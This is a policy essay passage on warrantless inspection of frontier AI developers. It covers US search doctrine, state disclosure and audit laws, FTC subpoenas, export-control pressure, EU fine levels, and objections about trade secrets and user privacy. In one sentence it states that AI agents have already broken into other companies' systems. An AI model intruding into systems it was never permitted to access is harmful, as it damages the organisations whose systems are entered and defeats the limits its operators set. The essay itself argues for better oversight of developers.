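Inspectors need no warrant in a few industries that the government regulates closely. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
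2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The law itself does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

By the time of *Patel*, the court had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which it said posed no clear and significant risk to public welfare. Hotels needed licences and had to follow many rules, but this did not set them apart from most other businesses.

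The case based on risk is much stronger for frontier AI than for hotels, because AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems. Frontier AI's short history of regulation does not necessarily defeat that case. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the case about mines, the court rejected the idea that only long-standing regulation counts, because that rule would prevent inspectors from ever making unannounced visits to a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power.

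But American law does not yet regulate AI closely. State laws mainly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, and are far less detailed than the safety rules for mines. Congress would probably have to set binding standards for how developers test and secure their models before a court would accept the comparison to mining.

It is also hard to show that inspections without a warrant are necessary. Surprise has some value, because someone at a developer could delete logs within minutes. But a judge can issue a warrant in secret, and the law could require developers to preserve their records at all times. A serious examination of a model takes days and requires help from the company's engineers, so taking an hour to get a warrant would add little delay.

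Legal scholars have warned against relying on such exceptions. In *Disentangling Administrative Searches* (2011), Eve Brensike Primus argues that courts have confused searches that cover everyone in a place or activity with searches aimed at groups with reduced privacy rights, and that this confusion has stripped both of their safeguards. An annual inspection of every large developer would be of the first kind, and its main protection against abuse is that it treats everyone alike. That protection would be lost if officials could also inspect whichever company they chose. Congress would do better to write a law that works with warrants and subpoenas than to risk relying on a fifth exception.

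### What the states let anyone inspect

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest developers, but only the Illinois law requires an outsider to examine them.

| Law | In force from | What the developer must publish or report | Routine outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework; serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
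| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | A safety framework, updated every year; reports on new models; summaries of risk assessments | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

SB 53 also requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally. This avoids some of the uncertainty about the EU Act, but the developer makes the assessment itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check them. So far the law relies much more on trust than on checks. California can compare a company's reports with what whistleblowers tell it, but SB 53 doesn't let officials inspect the model itself. The Carnegie report's recommendations include a stronger evaluation system and fuller incident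 reporting.

The Illinois audit law goes further and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An audit of whether a company follows the law may still consist of reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing the model. The usual doubts about auditors' independence will also apply if developers choose and pay them.

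California has begun to address auditor quality, although SB 53 does not require an audit. Under SB 813, a state agency will ask working groups to develop standards. AB 1405 creates a public register and bans anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures could make an Illinois audit more trustworthy, and a state that wants to require audits later will already have people qualified to do them.

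The Constitution may still apply to an inspection when a private auditor conducts it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had strongly encouraged the tests. A developer could make the same argument about an audit that a state requires. The state's safest response, following *Patel*, would be to give the developer a chance to object before any penalty.

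### Federal pressure without an inspection law

Congress has not passed an equivalent of Article 92. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, under the bill the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, evaluators would not need a licence, and some state laws would be overridden. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would revise it.

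Requiring an official to convince a court would protect developers from arbitrary orders. But the official would need evidence that a catastrophe is imminent, and the company would hold much of that evidence. Such a bill's power to block would be useless without a strong power to inspect.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, can already demand evidence from companies. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A company can contest such a demand, and the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it, so the procedure fits *Patel* well.

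The FTC can investigate a narrower range of subjects than the Commission can. It can ask whether a company misled its customers, for example by promising that nobody reads their conversations when staff do. It has a weaker basis for asking whether a model could help someone build a weapon if the company never claimed that it couldn't. Documents and testimony also can't replace a test of the model.

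Export controls give the government a cruder kind of influence. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, which returned on July 1. The action was not an inspection, and export law gives officials no general right to examine a model's weights or logs. But a developer that has lost its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to agree the next time the government asks for access. The same pressure may have influenced the six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September.

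Access obtained this way lacks most of the protections in the EU's procedure. Article 92 requires the Commission to give its reasons and a deadline, and Article 101 gives the developer a hearing before any fine. American export law exempts export-control decisions from the statute companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. The government may have had a good reason to act in June, but a threat to stop sales is a poor substitute for an inspection law, because outsiders can't tell what the company agreed to or why.

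### What a refusal costs

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about 11 days of turnover. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Under the California and New York laws, the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, whatever the size of the company. Both laws reserve their main obligations for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold, and about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

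| Annual revenue (in euros or dollars) | EU maximum | As a share of revenue | A $1 million fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 15 million | 3% | 0.2% |
| 5 billion | 150 million | 3% | 0.02% |
| 20 billion | 600 million | 3% | 0.005% |

Ignoring exchange rates, the largest company in the table would have to commit 600 violations at $1 million each to owe as much as the EU could fine it for one. The fines also cover different conduct, since the EU can fine a developer for shutting out its inspectors, while California does not require developers to admit inspectors.

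Even the EU's fine may be too small on its own. If an inspection would reveal a flaw that forced a developer to withdraw a model for three months, at a cost of €1.5 billion, it would be cheaper to refuse the inspection and pay a €600 million fine. But the Commission could order the model off the market anyway, perhaps for longer. That threat probably does more than the fine to make a large company admit inspectors, but it works only if the Commission would really deprive European businesses of a model they use every day.

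Small American fines still have some use. A company could lose customers after a public finding that it hid an incident, and lawyers for anyone the incident harmed would quote the finding in court. But these consequences fall mainly on companies that get caught, and fewer will be caught without inspections.

### Objections from industry and civil-liberties advocates

Developers fear that inspection would expose their secrets. An inspector with the weights and employee-level access could leak them, and a government office that holds several companies' secrets would attract spies. The EU's rules bind experts to confidentiality and require the Commission to check their security beforehand, but these safeguards can fail. It would be safer for inspectors to work on the developer's premises or in an enclave and take away only their results. Developers in the United States may also have a constitutional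 claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to protect. The ruling is a reason to limit what inspectors may disclose, but it doesn't prevent inspection.

A second complaint is that nobody yet knows how to inspect these systems well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A law that required today's tests could waste much effort and certify unsafe models. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a right of access, since inspectors are unlikely to develop better methods if companies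 decide what they may try.

Civil-liberties advocates have more reason to worry about what officials do once they have access. The police in *Burger* used an administrative inspection to find evidence of a crime, and the court allowed it. An AI inspector who opened conversation logs to check a safeguard could come across a user's confession, or be told to look for one. Investigators could then get a user's chats without the warrant they normally need. An inspection law can prevent this by requiring inspectors to use invented prompts wherever possible, and by barring them from passing on what they learn about users except to prevent imminent serious harm.

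A government could also use inspections to influence what a model tells people. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answers about an election could order one evaluation after another until the company changed them. Published reasons and a right to go to court make this harder, and a neutral timetable makes it easier to notice when one company gets more than its share of inspections. In the EU, the Commission requests access, appoints the experts and imposes the fine, so the courts are the main outside check, and they may take years. An independent body that reviewed each request within a few days would give developers and users some protection before the inspection.
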